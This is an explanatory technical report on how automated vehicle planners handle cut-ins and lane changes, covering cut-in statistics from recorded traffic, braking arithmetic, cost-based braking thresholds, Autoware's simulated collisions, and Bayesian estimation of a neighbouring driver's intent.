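# Cut-ins and lane changes as a failure mode for automated vehicle planners

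## Cut-ins, lane changes and the parts of a driving system

An automated vehicle measures the traffic around it, forecasts how that traffic will move over the next few seconds, and chooses its own path and speed accordingly. On a road with several lanes, much of the forecasting is about whether the cars alongside will change lanes. A cut-in is a lane change that puts one vehicle a short distance in front of another, so that the one behind may have to slow down.

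Cut-ins are difficult for automated vehicles because the vehicle must choose a speed before it can tell what the other driver is doing. A car drifting towards the lane line may be wandering within its lane, changing lanes, or starting a lane change that its driver will abandon. For the first second or so, these look much the same from outside. The automated vehicle may brake too late if it waits for certainty, but it will often brake unnecessarily if it reacts to every drift.

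In this report, the *ego vehicle* is the automated vehicle under design or test, and a *neighbouring vehicle* is any other vehicle close enough to enter the ego vehicle's path. *Longitudinal* means along the lane, and *lateral* means across it. A driver's *lateral intent* is whether the driver means to keep the lane, change it, or return to the original lane.

### One cut-in from the ego vehicle's side

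The Waymo Open Motion Dataset is a large set of traffic recordings from the cars of Waymo, a driverless taxi company. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses this dataset to reconstruct one cut-in at four moments and describes it with three quantities. The *gap* is the distance from the ego vehicle's front bumper to the neighbour's rear bumper. The *closing speed* is the ego vehicle's speed minus the neighbour's, so it is positive when the gap is shrinking. *Time to collision* is the gap divided by the closing speed, which gives the time until contact if both vehicles hold their speeds.

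| Moment | Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour starts to move sideways | 12.0 m | below zero (neighbour faster) | none |
| Neighbour crosses the lane boundary | 7.6 m | 3.0 m/s | 2.5 s |
| Neighbour is fully in the ego lane | 5.0 m | 4.4 m/s | 1.1 s |
| Three seconds later | 5.5 m | about 0 | over 3 s |

The lane change takes 2.5 seconds. At its start the neighbour is 12 m ahead in the next lane and travelling faster than the ego vehicle, so nothing in the longitudinal numbers calls for braking. The only sign of trouble is the sideways movement. Then the neighbour brakes as it enters, and by the time it is fully in the lane the ego vehicle is 1.1 seconds from hitting it. The Waymo car slows and the gap settles. (The published values do not quite fit together. Alhuraish and colleagues describe a gap that shrinks from the very start, which cannot happen while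 the car in front is the faster one. The order of events is clear enough.)

Time to collision often gives no warning at this stage. Alhuraish and colleagues extracted 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars, and in 91.4% of them time to collision was undefined at the moment of entry because the gap was not closing. *Time headway*, the gap divided by the ego vehicle's speed, partly makes up for this. It measures how long the ego vehicle takes to cover the distance to the car in front, whatever that car's speed. The median gap at entry was 7.58 m, a headway of about 0.55 seconds at 50 km/h, which leaves very little time to respond if the car in front brakes.

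*Why Studying Cut-ins?* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines four instants in any cut-in. At T0 the driver forms the intention to cut in, which nobody outside the car can observe. The vehicle starts to move sideways at T1, crosses the lane marking at T2, and stops moving sideways at T3. Between T0 and T1 the driver adjusts speed to line up with a gap, which takes almost no time if the gap is already in the right place.

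The Waymo example was quick. Li, Yang and Pan (2021), in *In-depth Analysis of Durations of Discretionary Lane Changes on Freeway*, timed 2,905 cars on a German motorway from the start of sideways movement to its end. The mean was 7.6 seconds for changes to the left and 7.8 seconds for changes to the right, with a range of 3.6 to 21.6 seconds. Heavy vehicles took 8.3 to 8.5 seconds on average. These figures depend heavily on when timing starts. Alhuraish and colleagues start timing only once the car crosses into the new lane, and their median is 0.6 seconds.

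### From sensors to brakes

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical driving system as a line of modules, each passing its output to the next. Sensors deliver camera images, radar echoes and laser range measurements. Localisation matches these to a map to find the ego vehicle's position. Perception then detects the vehicles in each frame and tracks each one across frames. In the test car used in *Prediction of Highway Lane Changes Based on Prototype Trajectories* (Augustin, Hofmann and Konigorski, 2019), the tracker output four numbers for each vehicle, two for position and one each for heading and speed. A camera supplied the lane markings separately, as curves.

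The *predictor* uses these tracks to forecast where each vehicle will be over the next several seconds. The *planner* receives the forecasts along with the map and the ego vehicle's position. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) divides planning into three stages: finding a path to the destination, choosing a behaviour (such as following or changing lane), and setting an exact motion. The control module turns that motion into steering, throttle and brake commands. Designers group these parts differently. According to *To New Beginnings* (2025), the widely used platforms Autoware and Apollo keep detection, tracking and prediction as separate submodules but count all three as perception.

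The planner receives a forecast of the neighbouring vehicle's motion, not the driver's intent. That forecast is computed from a track, which is estimated from noisy measurements, and any uncertainty that one module fails to pass on is lost to the next. Suppose the predictor gives a 70% chance that the neighbour stays in its lane and a 30% chance that it cuts in. If the predictor passes on only the more likely path, the planner plans as if the lane ahead will stay empty.

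*End-to-end* systems replace some or all of these hand-overs with learning. In the simplest version, a single neural network maps camera images to steering and acceleration, and engineers train the whole network at once on the final driving output. Nebot and Berrio Perez date Tesla's first system of this kind to version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, in 2024, when one network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules. Other designs keep more structure. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) contrasts methods that skip explicit perception and motion prediction with methods that learn them as side tasks. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, find that many influential systems still contain recognisable intermediate stages. These systems are end-to-end because their stages are trained together to improve the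 final plan.

Guan and colleagues point out that in a modular system, the predictor may produce futures that the planner cannot use. Joint training addresses this weakness, but it can't supply information that the sensors don't capture. Camera images may show no sign that a driver has decided to change lanes until the driver turns the wheel, and they can't show a decision the driver hasn't made yet. Merging the modules can also make uncertainty about what other drivers will do harder to see. Guan and colleagues judge that a network that outputs one fixed path is poorly suited to situations with several possible futures. If a neighbouring car might cut in, such a network can slow the vehicle slightly, which is the wrong response whether or not the car cuts in. Networks that output probabilities may be badly calibrated when the traffic differs from the training data, meaning that events given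 a 20% chance do not happen about 20% of the time.

### Why sideways movement is hard to forecast

Driving systems usually describe traffic in lane-relative coordinates, also known as the Frenet frame. *Unifying Decision Making and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving* (2026) defines *s* as the distance travelled along a reference path and *d* as the perpendicular distance from it. With the lane's centre line as the reference path, *d* is the *lateral offset* and its rate of change is the *lateral velocity*, so a car keeping to its lane has a *d* near zero on bends as well as straights. Augustin and colleagues computed the offset from the vehicle's distances to the left and right markings, and the lateral velocity from successive offsets, with a filter to smooth measurement noise.

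These coordinates show why small lateral errors matter. A car 1.8 m wide in the centre of a lane 3.6 m wide has 0.9 m to spare on each side, so if it moves 0.9 m sideways its flank touches the line. At 30 m/s, an error of 0.9 m along the lane is 0.03 seconds of travel and changes almost nothing, but the same error across the lane can decide whether two paths conflict at all. For Waymo's forecasting benchmark, *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021) sets separate error limits for the two directions, because a lateral error can mean the wrong lane while a longitudinal one means the wrong speed. *ModeSeq* (2024) reports that the longitudinal limit is twice the lateral one.

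The other difficulty is that a lane change begins gently. Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *The highD Dataset*, model the sideways path as a fifth-degree polynomial with no lateral speed and no lateral acceleration at either end. For a move from the centre of one lane to the centre of the next, those conditions fix the curve:

d(t) = W (10τ³ − 15τ⁴ + 6τ⁵), with τ = t/T

Here W is the lane width and T the duration. With W at 3.6 m and T at the 7.6 seconds that Li and colleagues measured for cars moving left, the car has shifted 0.07 m after one second, 0.42 m after two and 1.1 m after three. *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (2024), a study of human drivers, found that ordinary wander from the lane centre on straight road had a standard deviation of 0.24 m. In the idealised lane change, the offset passes 0.24 m after 1.6 seconds and the side of the car reaches the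 line after 2.7 seconds, so for about a second the offset is unusual but still harmless.

Lateral velocity gives an earlier but imperfect clue. On the same curve, it passes 0.2 m/s after roughly one second. Augustin and colleagues labelled any drift slower than 0.2 m/s as lane keeping, and they acknowledge that a method that uses only a vehicle's own motion can detect a lane change only once it has begun.

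Researchers who study recordings find the start of a lane change by working backwards. Lu and colleagues first find the moment when a car crosses the lane marking, then look back for the point from which its sideways speed rises steadily for a second and reaches at least 0.15 m/s. *On the quantification of the spatiotemporal impact* (2024) dates the start from the instant when the lateral position stops oscillating and moves steadily one way. Both rules rely on later movement, which the ego vehicle has not yet observed. Predictions also become less accurate further ahead. The best classifier in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti, 2026) was right 99.5% of the time about whether a car would change lane within one second and 89.2% of the time for six seconds, on a test set that balanced lane changes against lane keeping.

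### How cut-ins differ from other lane changes

Researchers have not agreed on how short the gap must be for a lane change to count as a cut-in. Alhuraish and colleagues require the neighbouring vehicle to be within 25 m when it enters the lane, and they set seven other conditions on speed, position and duration. Lu and colleagues consider an earlier study's limit of 75 m far too generous and try five limits of their own.

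Their data come from highD, a set of vehicle paths that Krajewski and colleagues extracted from 16.5 hours of drone video of German motorways, covering 110,000 vehicles. Lu and colleagues began with about 12,000 lane changes. They dropped those with no following vehicle in the new lane, those where the follower changed partway through, and those where either vehicle was almost stationary, which left 3,787. They counted a lane change as a cut-in if the gap to the follower at T1 was below a threshold. Thresholds of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 m gave 458, 760, 991, 1,219 and 1,395 cut-ins respectively. The remaining lane changes formed the comparison group.

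The table gives mean values under the narrowest and the widest rule. "Total speed change" adds up every gain and loss of speed in the period.

| Measure | 10 m rule: cut-ins / others | 30 m rule: cut-ins / others |
|---|---|---|
| Lane changer's total speed change, from 4 s before T1 to 1 s after (m/s) | 0.92 / 0.87 | 1.02 / 0.79 |
| Share of time the lane changer accelerates, within 1 s of T2 | 37% / 54% | 48% / 55% |
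| Lane changer's highest acceleration, within 1 s of T2 (m/s²) | 0.20 / 0.29 | 0.24 / 0.31 |
| Follower's lowest acceleration, from 4 s before T1 to 1 s after (m/s²) | −0.120 / −0.086 | −0.114 / −0.101 |
| Follower's total speed change, within 1 s of T2 (m/s) | 0.27 / 0.37 | 0.31 / 0.38 |

Lu and colleagues suggest that a driver who cuts in adjusts speed more beforehand, to fit the gap, and then has less room to accelerate while crossing the line. The following driver brakes a little more around the start of the manoeuvre and holds a steadier speed during the crossing.

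Lu and colleagues tested the differences with the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks all the events by a measured value and checks whether one group tends to rank higher, without assuming a bell-shaped distribution. Every comparison they tabulate is significant at the 95% level, but with thousands of events even a very small difference can be significant. The differences here are small. A deceleration of 0.12 m/s² is about one hundredth of gravity. The lane changer's speed changes of 0.92 and 0.87 m/s have standard deviations of around 0.5 m/s, so the measure could not be used to tell one event from another. They also tabulate only six of the twenty possible combinations of measure, vehicle and instant, and describe no correction for running so many tests.

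The comparison justifies keeping separate statistics for cut-ins, but it is of little use to a predictor because all its measures are longitudinal and don't describe how the car moves sideways. The ego vehicle can measure the gap to its neighbour at any time, but it has to predict whether the neighbour will move into its lane. The highD followers were also ordinary motorway traffic from 2017 and 2018, and people may treat automated vehicles differently. Alhuraish and colleagues found a median gap of 7.58 m for cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars, against 9.57 m ahead of human-driven ones. Part of that difference may arise because Waymo cars leave more room in front.

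### Two settings

In the first setting, the ego vehicle keeps its lane and a neighbour may enter it, as in the Waymo example. In the second, the ego vehicle is changing lanes and another vehicle may want the same gap. On a three-lane road, a car in the left lane and an ego vehicle in the right lane can both choose the same space in the middle lane, or the car behind that space may speed up and close it.

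When the ego vehicle changes lanes, its own sideways movement adds little uncertainty. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025) measured production cars in live traffic and found that lane changes by the assistance system were shorter on average than manual ones, and that the system's lateral speed followed nearly the same course at different travelling speeds. The uncertainty is still about the other driver. The planner can respond to a neighbour's cut-in mainly by changing speed, but in its own lane change it can also wait or turn back partway. If it turns back, the drivers around it have to interpret an aborted lane change.

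## What a wrong guess about a neighbour's sideways movement costs

If an automated vehicle mistakes a neighbour's cut-in for ordinary drift, it can brake too late and hit the car in front. If it mistakes ordinary drift for a cut-in, it can brake unnecessarily, which is uncomfortable for passengers and leaves less room for the driver behind. Reducing one error usually increases the other, so the planner's designer has to decide how much of each to accept.

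### Late braking

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s (108 km/h). A neighbour in the next lane drives at 20 m/s, and its rear bumper is 30 m ahead. The closing speed is 10 m/s and the time to collision is 3 seconds. If the neighbour moves over and holds its speed, the ego vehicle must slow by 10 m/s before the gap closes.

A car that brakes with constant deceleration *a* loses a speed *v* over a distance of v²/2a. Measured relative to the neighbour, that speed is the closing speed and that distance is the gap. The smallest constant deceleration that avoids contact is therefore:

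a = (closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

With a 30 m gap, the required deceleration is 100/60, or 1.67 m/s², which is gentle braking. Every second without braking shortens the gap by 10 m.

Meanwhile the neighbour is moving sideways. Suppose the lanes are 3.5 m wide and both cars are 1.8 m wide and centred in their lanes, leaving 0.85 m on either side of each car. If the neighbour drifts at a steady 1 m/s, its side reaches the lane line after 0.85 seconds. After another 0.85 m, at 1.7 seconds, it starts to be partly in front of the ego vehicle. The table shows both movements for an ego vehicle that has not yet braked.

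| Time | Neighbour's sideways position | Gap | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | centre of its own lane | 30 m | 1.67 m/s² |
| 0.85 s | side touches the lane line | 21.5 m | 2.3 m/s² |
| 1.0 s | 0.15 m over the line | 20 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 1.7 s | starts to overlap the ego vehicle's path | 13 m | 3.8 m/s² |
| 2.0 s | overlaps by 0.3 m | 10 m | 5.0 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | overlaps by 0.8 m | 5 m | 10 m/s² |
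| 3.0 s | overlaps by 1.3 m | 0 m | contact |

The deceleration needed doubles each time the gap halves, so the same delay adds more to it later than earlier. The first second of delay adds 0.8 m/s², while the half-second from 2.0 to 2.5 seconds adds 5 m/s². At 2.5 seconds, the ego vehicle needs to decelerate at slightly more than the acceleration of gravity, which exceeds the grip of normal tyres.

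The actual deadline is earlier, because brakes take time to build up force. *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tran, Riviere and colleagues, 2026) uses figures from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) for a driver making an emergency stop, in which the brakes take 0.6 seconds to reach a maximum deceleration of 7.6 m/s². With those brakes, the ego vehicle has to start braking by about 2.05 seconds. The neighbour begins to overlap its path at 1.7 seconds, so a planner that waits for the overlap has about a third of a second left to start braking. If it starts at 2.5 seconds, it will hit the neighbour at about 5 m/s, even if the brakes reach full force instantly.

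These numbers are somewhat optimistic, because they allow the two cars to end up bumper to bumper and assume that the neighbour holds its speed. In the Waymo cut-in described earlier, the neighbour braked as it entered the lane. If this neighbour brakes at 2 m/s², the ego vehicle must brake 2 m/s² harder from that moment, and the gap closes increasingly fast until it does.

A planner that waits for a later sign of a cut-in has to brake harder. *Comparative Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Strategies at Highway Merges*, by Mullakkal-Babu, Wang and colleagues, compares a predictive system, which acts at the start of the cut-in, with a reactive one, which acts only when the other car crosses the lane boundary. In the running example, a predictive system would need to brake at 1.67 m/s². A reactive one would need 2.3 m/s² if it acts when the side of the car reaches the line, or 4.0 m/s²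 if it waits for the car's centre to get there. The reactive system's one clear advantage is that it never brakes for a neighbour that wanders but stays inside its own lane.

### Unnecessary braking

Now suppose the neighbour was only wandering. The ego vehicle brakes, the neighbour drifts back to the middle of its lane, and the ego vehicle speeds up again. The passengers feel a jolt they can't explain. The driver behind sees brake lights with no obvious cause and has to respond.

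The effect on the driver behind is easy to estimate. Suppose that this driver copies the ego vehicle's braking exactly, but *r* seconds later. Until the following car has caught up with the change, it is travelling faster than the ego vehicle, and the distance between them shrinks by a total of:

lost distance = (speed the ego vehicle sheds) × r

Tran and colleagues cite JAMA figures that allow a careful driver 0.4 seconds to judge a risk and 0.75 seconds to get the brakes working, a total of 1.15 seconds. With that delay, the following car loses 1.9 m of its gap if the ego vehicle brakes at 1.67 m/s² for one second and then stops braking, and 11.5 m if the ego vehicle slows all the way to the neighbour's 20 m/s. A driver following half a second behind at 30 m/s starts with only 15 m. That driver still avoids a collision, but one who takes 1.5 seconds to react, or who brakes less firmly,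 may not.

Most unnecessary braking does far less harm than a collision, but it can happen far more often, because cars drift often and cut in only occasionally. Suppose a planner on a real road applies a classifier that is right 89.2% of the time, like the six-second one from Kılınç and colleagues, to 1,000 drifts, of which 50 are cut-ins. It detects about 45 of the cut-ins but also flags about 103 of the 950 cars that are staying in their lanes, so roughly seven in ten of its alarms are false alarms. The one-in-twenty rate is an assumption, but the proportion of false alarms will be high whenever cut-ins are a small share of the drifts.

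A vehicle can also brake harder than necessary for a cut-in that does happen. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the open-source driving system Autoware avoided every collision in their simulated cut-in test but over-reacted in 81% of cases, which a collision count alone would not show.

### The probability at which braking becomes worthwhile

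Let *p* be the probability that the neighbour will cut in. Let *B* be the cost of braking when it does not, and *M* the extra cost of failing to brake now when it does. If the planner brakes, it risks an average cost of (1 − p)B. If it holds its speed, it risks an average cost of pM. Braking is the better choice when pM is larger than (1 − p)B, which rearranges to:

p > B / (B + M)

If missing a cut-in is nine times as bad as braking unnecessarily, the planner should brake once the probability of a cut-in passes 10%. If the two errors are equally bad, it should wait until a cut-in is more likely than not.

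Missing a cut-in and braking for one that never happens both have worse consequences as the gap closes. Early on, a planner that wrongly holds its speed can still brake half a second later, only somewhat harder. When the gap is short, the same half-second delay can make a collision unavoidable. Unnecessary braking is also worse at a short gap, because the planner would have to brake harder.

The running example can put numbers on this. Let the cost of braking be the square of the deceleration, so that braking twice as hard is four times as bad. Let a collision cost 2,500 on the same scale, which is 100 times the cost of braking at 5 m/s². Suppose also that the planner will know what the neighbour is doing after a certain wait. If it brakes now, it pays the present cost whatever the neighbour does. If it waits, it pays nothing when the drift was wander and the later, higher cost when it was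 a cut-in. In terms of the formula, B is the present cost and M is the later cost minus the present one, so the threshold becomes:

threshold = (cost of braking now) / (cost after waiting, if the neighbour cuts in)

At the start, braking costs 1.67², or 2.78. Half a second later it would cost 2.0², or 4. The threshold is 2.78/4, or 69%.

| Time | Deceleration needed now | Threshold if the planner will know in 0.5 s | Threshold if the planner will know in 1 s |
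|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.67 m/s² | 69% | 44% |
| 0.5 s | 2.0 m/s² | 64% | 36% |
| 1.0 s | 2.5 m/s² | 56% | 25% |
| 1.5 s | 3.3 m/s² | 44% | 0.4% |
| 2.0 s | 5.0 m/s² | 1% | 1% |

The threshold falls slowly at first, then sharply. With a half-second wait, it drops from 44% to 1% between 1.5 and 2.0 seconds, because at 2.0 seconds any further wait would require braking at 10 m/s², which the tyres cannot deliver. With a one-second wait, the sharp drop comes half a second earlier. The threshold rises slightly in the last column, from 0.4% to 1%, because harder braking carries a larger penalty while the penalty for a collision stays the same. At 2.5 seconds the calculation no longer applies, since braking can only make the collision less severe.

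The exact percentages depend on the invented costs, but the threshold still drops sharply as long as a collision is much worse than hard braking. A fixed threshold of 50% would be sensible for the first second of this example but reckless after that. A fixed threshold of 1% would make the planner brake for almost every drift, even when there was plenty of time to wait.

In the running example, the neighbour is clearly in the ego lane by 2.0 seconds, so any reasonable predictor would give a cut-in probability close to 100%. The low threshold matters more when a neighbour hovers near the line and the gap is down to 10 m. The right action then depends on whether the chance of a sudden cut-in is 0.5% or 2%, and a predictor can only tell those apart if it is well calibrated at very low probabilities. The calculation also allows only two actions, braking as hard as the cut-in would require or not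 braking at all. A planner that eases off slightly at the start gives up little and has more time to find out whether the neighbour will cut in.

### Autoware in simulated cut-ins

The arithmetic treats the neighbour's sideways speed as known, but a planner has to rely on the predictor's estimate. In *Autoware Safety Analysis in cutin, cutout, and deceleration scenarios*, a study at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (JAIST), Tran, Tomita and Aoki (2025) examined what happens when that estimate is too low. They ran Autoware in simulation against situations from JAMA's safety framework. Some customised versions of Autoware already carry passengers on public roads.

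JAMA builds its scenarios by combining the shape of the road with the positions and movements of the surrounding vehicles. The current edition of its framework, *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0*, lists the cut-in on controlled-access highways as scenario number 4. The JAIST team took three types of scenario from the framework, all on roads away from intersections: cut-ins; cut-outs, in which the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary vehicle; and decelerations, in which the car ahead brakes suddenly.

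*A Runtime Verification Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems* describes the software behind the tests. A script sets the ego vehicle's starting point, destination and maximum speed, along with the route, speed and lane changes of every other vehicle. A monitor logs each vehicle's actual position in the simulation and Autoware's internal decisions, such as its planned path. A checking program then compares the log with safety requirements written in temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about what must always or eventually happen. The log can be used to look for the module that went wrong as well as the collision itself.

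Tran, Tomita and Aoki ran Autoware in two sensor modes, one using only lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and the other combining lidar with camera images. They report that Autoware failed to prevent collisions in some cases, particularly at high speed and when other vehicles moved sideways quickly. They demonstrate one collision of each type. The last column of the table applies the braking formula to their figures, assuming the ego vehicle braked the moment the manoeuvre began.

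| Scenario | Speeds | Distance at the start | Sideways speed | Sensor modes with a collision | Deceleration needed at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | ego 30 km/h, neighbour 10 km/h | 11 m | 1.6 m/s | both | 1.4 m/s² |
| Cut-out | both cars 50 km/h | 45.8 m to the stationary vehicle | 1.6 m/s | both | 2.1 m/s² |
| Deceleration | both cars 20 km/h, front car then stops at 1 g | 11 m (two seconds of travel) | none | lidar with camera | 1.2 m/s² |

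None of these situations required hard braking at the outset. In the cut-in, the closing speed is 20 km/h, or 5.6 m/s, so the vehicles collide after 2.0 seconds if neither brakes. With the lane and car widths of the running example, the neighbour starts to overlap the ego vehicle's path after 1.1 seconds. If the ego vehicle starts braking then, it needs to brake at 3.0 m/s² to avoid a collision. If it waits until 1.5 seconds, it needs 5.8 m/s². The speeds are much lower than on a motorway, but the short gap leaves even less time.

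JAIST's *New Verification Framework Uncovers Safety Lapses in Self-Driving System Autoware* attributes many of the failures to faulty prediction. Autoware often predicted that other cars would change lanes slowly, so the ego vehicle braked late when one moved over quickly.

A slow forecast can delay braking even when it gets the direction right. Suppose the predictor puts the neighbour's sideways speed in the cut-in at 0.5 m/s (an illustrative figure, not a measurement from the study) instead of 1.6 m/s. After 2.0 seconds, when the ego vehicle's front would draw level with the neighbour's rear, the forecast has the neighbour 1.0 m from where it began, but it needs to move 1.7 m to be in the way. The planner therefore calculates 0.7 m of clear space between the two cars at the moment when they would in fact collide, and nothing in the forecast calls for hard braking until it changes. Tran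 and colleagues confirm in their 2026 follow-up that Autoware had at least predicted the general direction of motion correctly in the cut-in tests.

The sideways speed in the demonstrated cut-in was 1.6 m/s, somewhat higher than the 1.0 to 1.4 m/s that the follow-up gives as the most common values in JAMA's data. A predictor tuned to ordinary lane changes will be least accurate for quick ones, which also leave the least time to correct a mistake.

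Slow forecasts cannot explain all the collisions. In the deceleration scenario no car moves sideways, yet Autoware still hit the car in front when it used lidar and camera together. The lidar-only mode generally did better across the tests. JAIST's researchers suggest that inaccurate object detection from the camera images added noise to the combined data. That could also have affected the cut-ins, since a predictor that receives a poor track will misjudge the sideways speed whatever it assumes about lane changes. Researchers could test this directly by giving the planner the neighbour's true future path and checking which collisions disappear. Without that test, slow forecasts are a plausible main cause of the cut-in failures, but how much they contributed is uncertain.

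### The comparison with a careful driver

A collision in simulation may only mean that the test was impossible to pass. JAMA therefore provides a simulated competent and careful human driver, whose performance an automated vehicle should at least match. According to Tran, Tomita and Aoki, that driver would have avoided a collision in the cases where Autoware crashed, including the cut-in at 30 and 10 km/h. By JAMA's standard, Autoware should have avoided these collisions.

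Tran and colleagues note that JAMA publishes benchmarks for cut-ins, cut-outs and decelerations but not the models or simulation code that produced them. This weakens the comparison because other researchers can't check how close the careful driver came to a collision, or whether a slightly slower reaction would have changed the result. That could matter a great deal for a cut-in near the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable.

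The demonstrated crashes also do not give a failure rate. They show that this version of Autoware, released in July 2024, could fail at cut-ins that the careful driver survives. To estimate how often it would fail on a road, the team would need to know how often each combination of gap, closing speed and sideways speed occurs there. They would also need repeated runs, because identical scenarios in the 2026 follow-up sometimes ended in a collision on one run and not on another. The results differed because the simulator, the software connecting it to Autoware and the timing of messages all vary slightly.

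Simulated neighbours are simpler than real ones. Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Simulation to Verification* that the original scripting language had only a few built-in behaviours, such as following a lane or changing lanes, and could trigger them only at a set time or distance. For example, a script could not make a car start moving when the ego vehicle passed a certain speed. A human driver who notices the ego vehicle approaching may speed up, hesitate or turn back. Real sensors also face rain, glare and dirt, which the JAIST team left for later work.

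The 2026 follow-up tested a later version of Autoware against a different danger, an oncoming car that swerves into the ego vehicle's lane to avoid an obstacle. Tran and colleagues added a separate module that triggers emergency braking whenever the estimated time to collision with any detected object drops below two seconds. At speeds from 14 to 40 km/h, Autoware collided in 44 of 72 runs without the module and in 3 of 72 with it. In many of the 44 crashes, therefore, Autoware could have stopped in time but braked too late.

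But every run in that comparison contained a real intrusion, and the results include collisions and near misses but not unnecessary braking. The three scenario types in the 2025 study were also real hazards. A planner that braked for every drift would have done better in all of these tests, although it would be intolerable on a road. A test that measures unnecessary braking must include neighbours that drift towards the line and then stay in their own lane.

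## Reading a neighbour's intent from its motion

Whether to brake or wait depends on how likely the neighbour is to cut in. The predictor has to estimate this from the neighbour's movement and the surrounding traffic.

### The available cues

Some cues come from the traffic situation and can appear before the neighbour moves sideways. Others come from the sideways movement itself, and the times given for these apply to the idealised 7.6-second lane change described earlier, at 30 m/s.

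| Cue | When it appears | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour's lane is slower than the next one | Often before any sideways movement | Many drivers stay where they are |
| Shrinking gap ahead of the neighbour | Often before any sideways movement | The driver may brake instead |
| Merging lane | As soon as the map shows the lane ending | The driver must move over, but the timing is open |
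| Indicator | Before or after the movement starts | Some drivers never signal |
| Lateral velocity | Passes 0.2 m/s after about 1 second | Ordinary wander also produces it |
| Heading | About 0.4 degrees after 1 second | The angle is hard to measure |
| Lateral offset | Exceeds typical wander (0.24 m) after 1.6 seconds | Some drivers sit off-centre |

The early cues are weak because they show only that a driver has a reason to change lanes. *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008), a study of recorded US motorway traffic, compared the speeds of the car ahead in the new lane and the car ahead in the old one. On average, the new lane's speed advantage grew by about 1 m/s before the lane change, a difference that many drivers tolerate without changing lanes.

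Gaps in the next lane help predict lane changes more at motorway entries and exits than on straight motorway. In *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) estimate how long a gap will stay open and subtract the time the car would need to change lanes, which gives a time margin. They score predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of predicted lane changes that are right) with recall (the share of actual lane changes detected). Without the time margin and related features, F1 for predictions three seconds ahead fell from 0.853 to 0.826 at entries and exits, but only from 0.887 to 0.880 on straight motorway.

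The indicator is the one cue that drivers give on purpose, but it often comes late. Lin and Bao (2019), in *The Effect of Turn Signal Onset on Lateral Performance Measures*, examined 31,211 overtaking manoeuvres. Drivers signalled for about 70% of lane changes, but half of those signals came after the lane change had begun, so the indicator gave advance warning only about a third of the time. It may be least helpful in the most dangerous lane changes. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, studied 135 lane changes that ended in a crash or near-crash. Drivers signalled in 85% of planned moves to the left, but only 24% of unplanned ones.

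A car's heading is its angle to the lane, which is roughly its lateral velocity divided by its forward speed, in radians. A lateral velocity of 0.2 m/s gives a heading of only 0.4 degrees at 30 m/s but 1.1 degrees at 10 m/s, so heading is more useful in slow traffic.

A predictor does better when it combines these cues. Kılınç and colleagues tested a rule that flags a lane change whenever lateral velocity passes a threshold, and it was the least accurate of their methods for predictions three or more seconds ahead. Information about the surrounding vehicles improved their best classifier, mainly at these longer horizons.

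### Updating the probability

Recursive Bayesian estimation is a standard way to combine cues over time. The predictor repeats four steps:

1. Start with the *prior*, the probability of a lane change before the new observation.
2. Adjust it for the chance that the driver has changed intent since the last observation.
3. Multiply the probability of each possible intent by its *likelihood*, which is how probable the new observation would be if the driver had that intent.
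4. Divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 100%. The result is the *posterior*, and it becomes the prior for the next observation.

Suppose that 5% of neighbours in some situation are changing lanes and the other 95% are wandering. The predictor observes a drift towards the line. Such an observation has a likelihood of 0.6 under a lane change and 0.05 under wander. Leaving out step 2 for now:

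- Lane change: 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.030
- Wander: 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475
- Posterior for a lane change: 0.030 / (0.030 + 0.0475) = 39%

The drift is 12 times as likely under a lane change as under wander, but wander was 19 times as common to begin with, so it remains the better bet. A second, independent drift observation reverses this:

- Lane change: 0.387 × 0.6 = 0.232
- Wander: 0.613 × 0.05 = 0.031
- Posterior for a lane change: 0.232 / (0.232 + 0.031) = 88%

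If the neighbour stops drifting, each observation of no drift has a likelihood of 0.4 under a lane change and 0.95 under wander. Without step 2, three such observations in a row lower the probability of a lane change from 88% to 76%, then 57%, then 36%, so the predictor responds slowly when a driver turns back. If the predictor allows for one lane changer in ten giving up between observations, the probability falls to 62% and then 35%, so two observations lower it about as far as three did before.

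### Why repeated observations cause overconfidence

The rise from 39% to 88% is justified only if the two observations are independent given what the driver is doing, and successive measurements of a moving car are not independent in this way. The highD recordings contain 25 frames per second, and a car that is 0.3 m off-centre in one frame will be in almost the same place 0.04 seconds later, whatever its driver intends.

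Suppose that after one drift observation, the next frame shows drift again with a probability of 0.95 under a lane change and 0.90 under wander. The second frame is then almost worthless as evidence:

- Lane change: 0.387 × 0.95 = 0.368
- Wander: 0.613 × 0.90 = 0.552
- Posterior for a lane change: 40%

A predictor that treats the two frames as independent still gives 88%. After five frames it gives 99.99%, even though the frames together are close to a single piece of evidence. This overconfidence can change what the vehicle does. In the earlier braking example, the threshold for braking one second into the drift was 56% if the neighbour's intent would be clear half a second later, so a planner would brake at 88% but wait at 40%.

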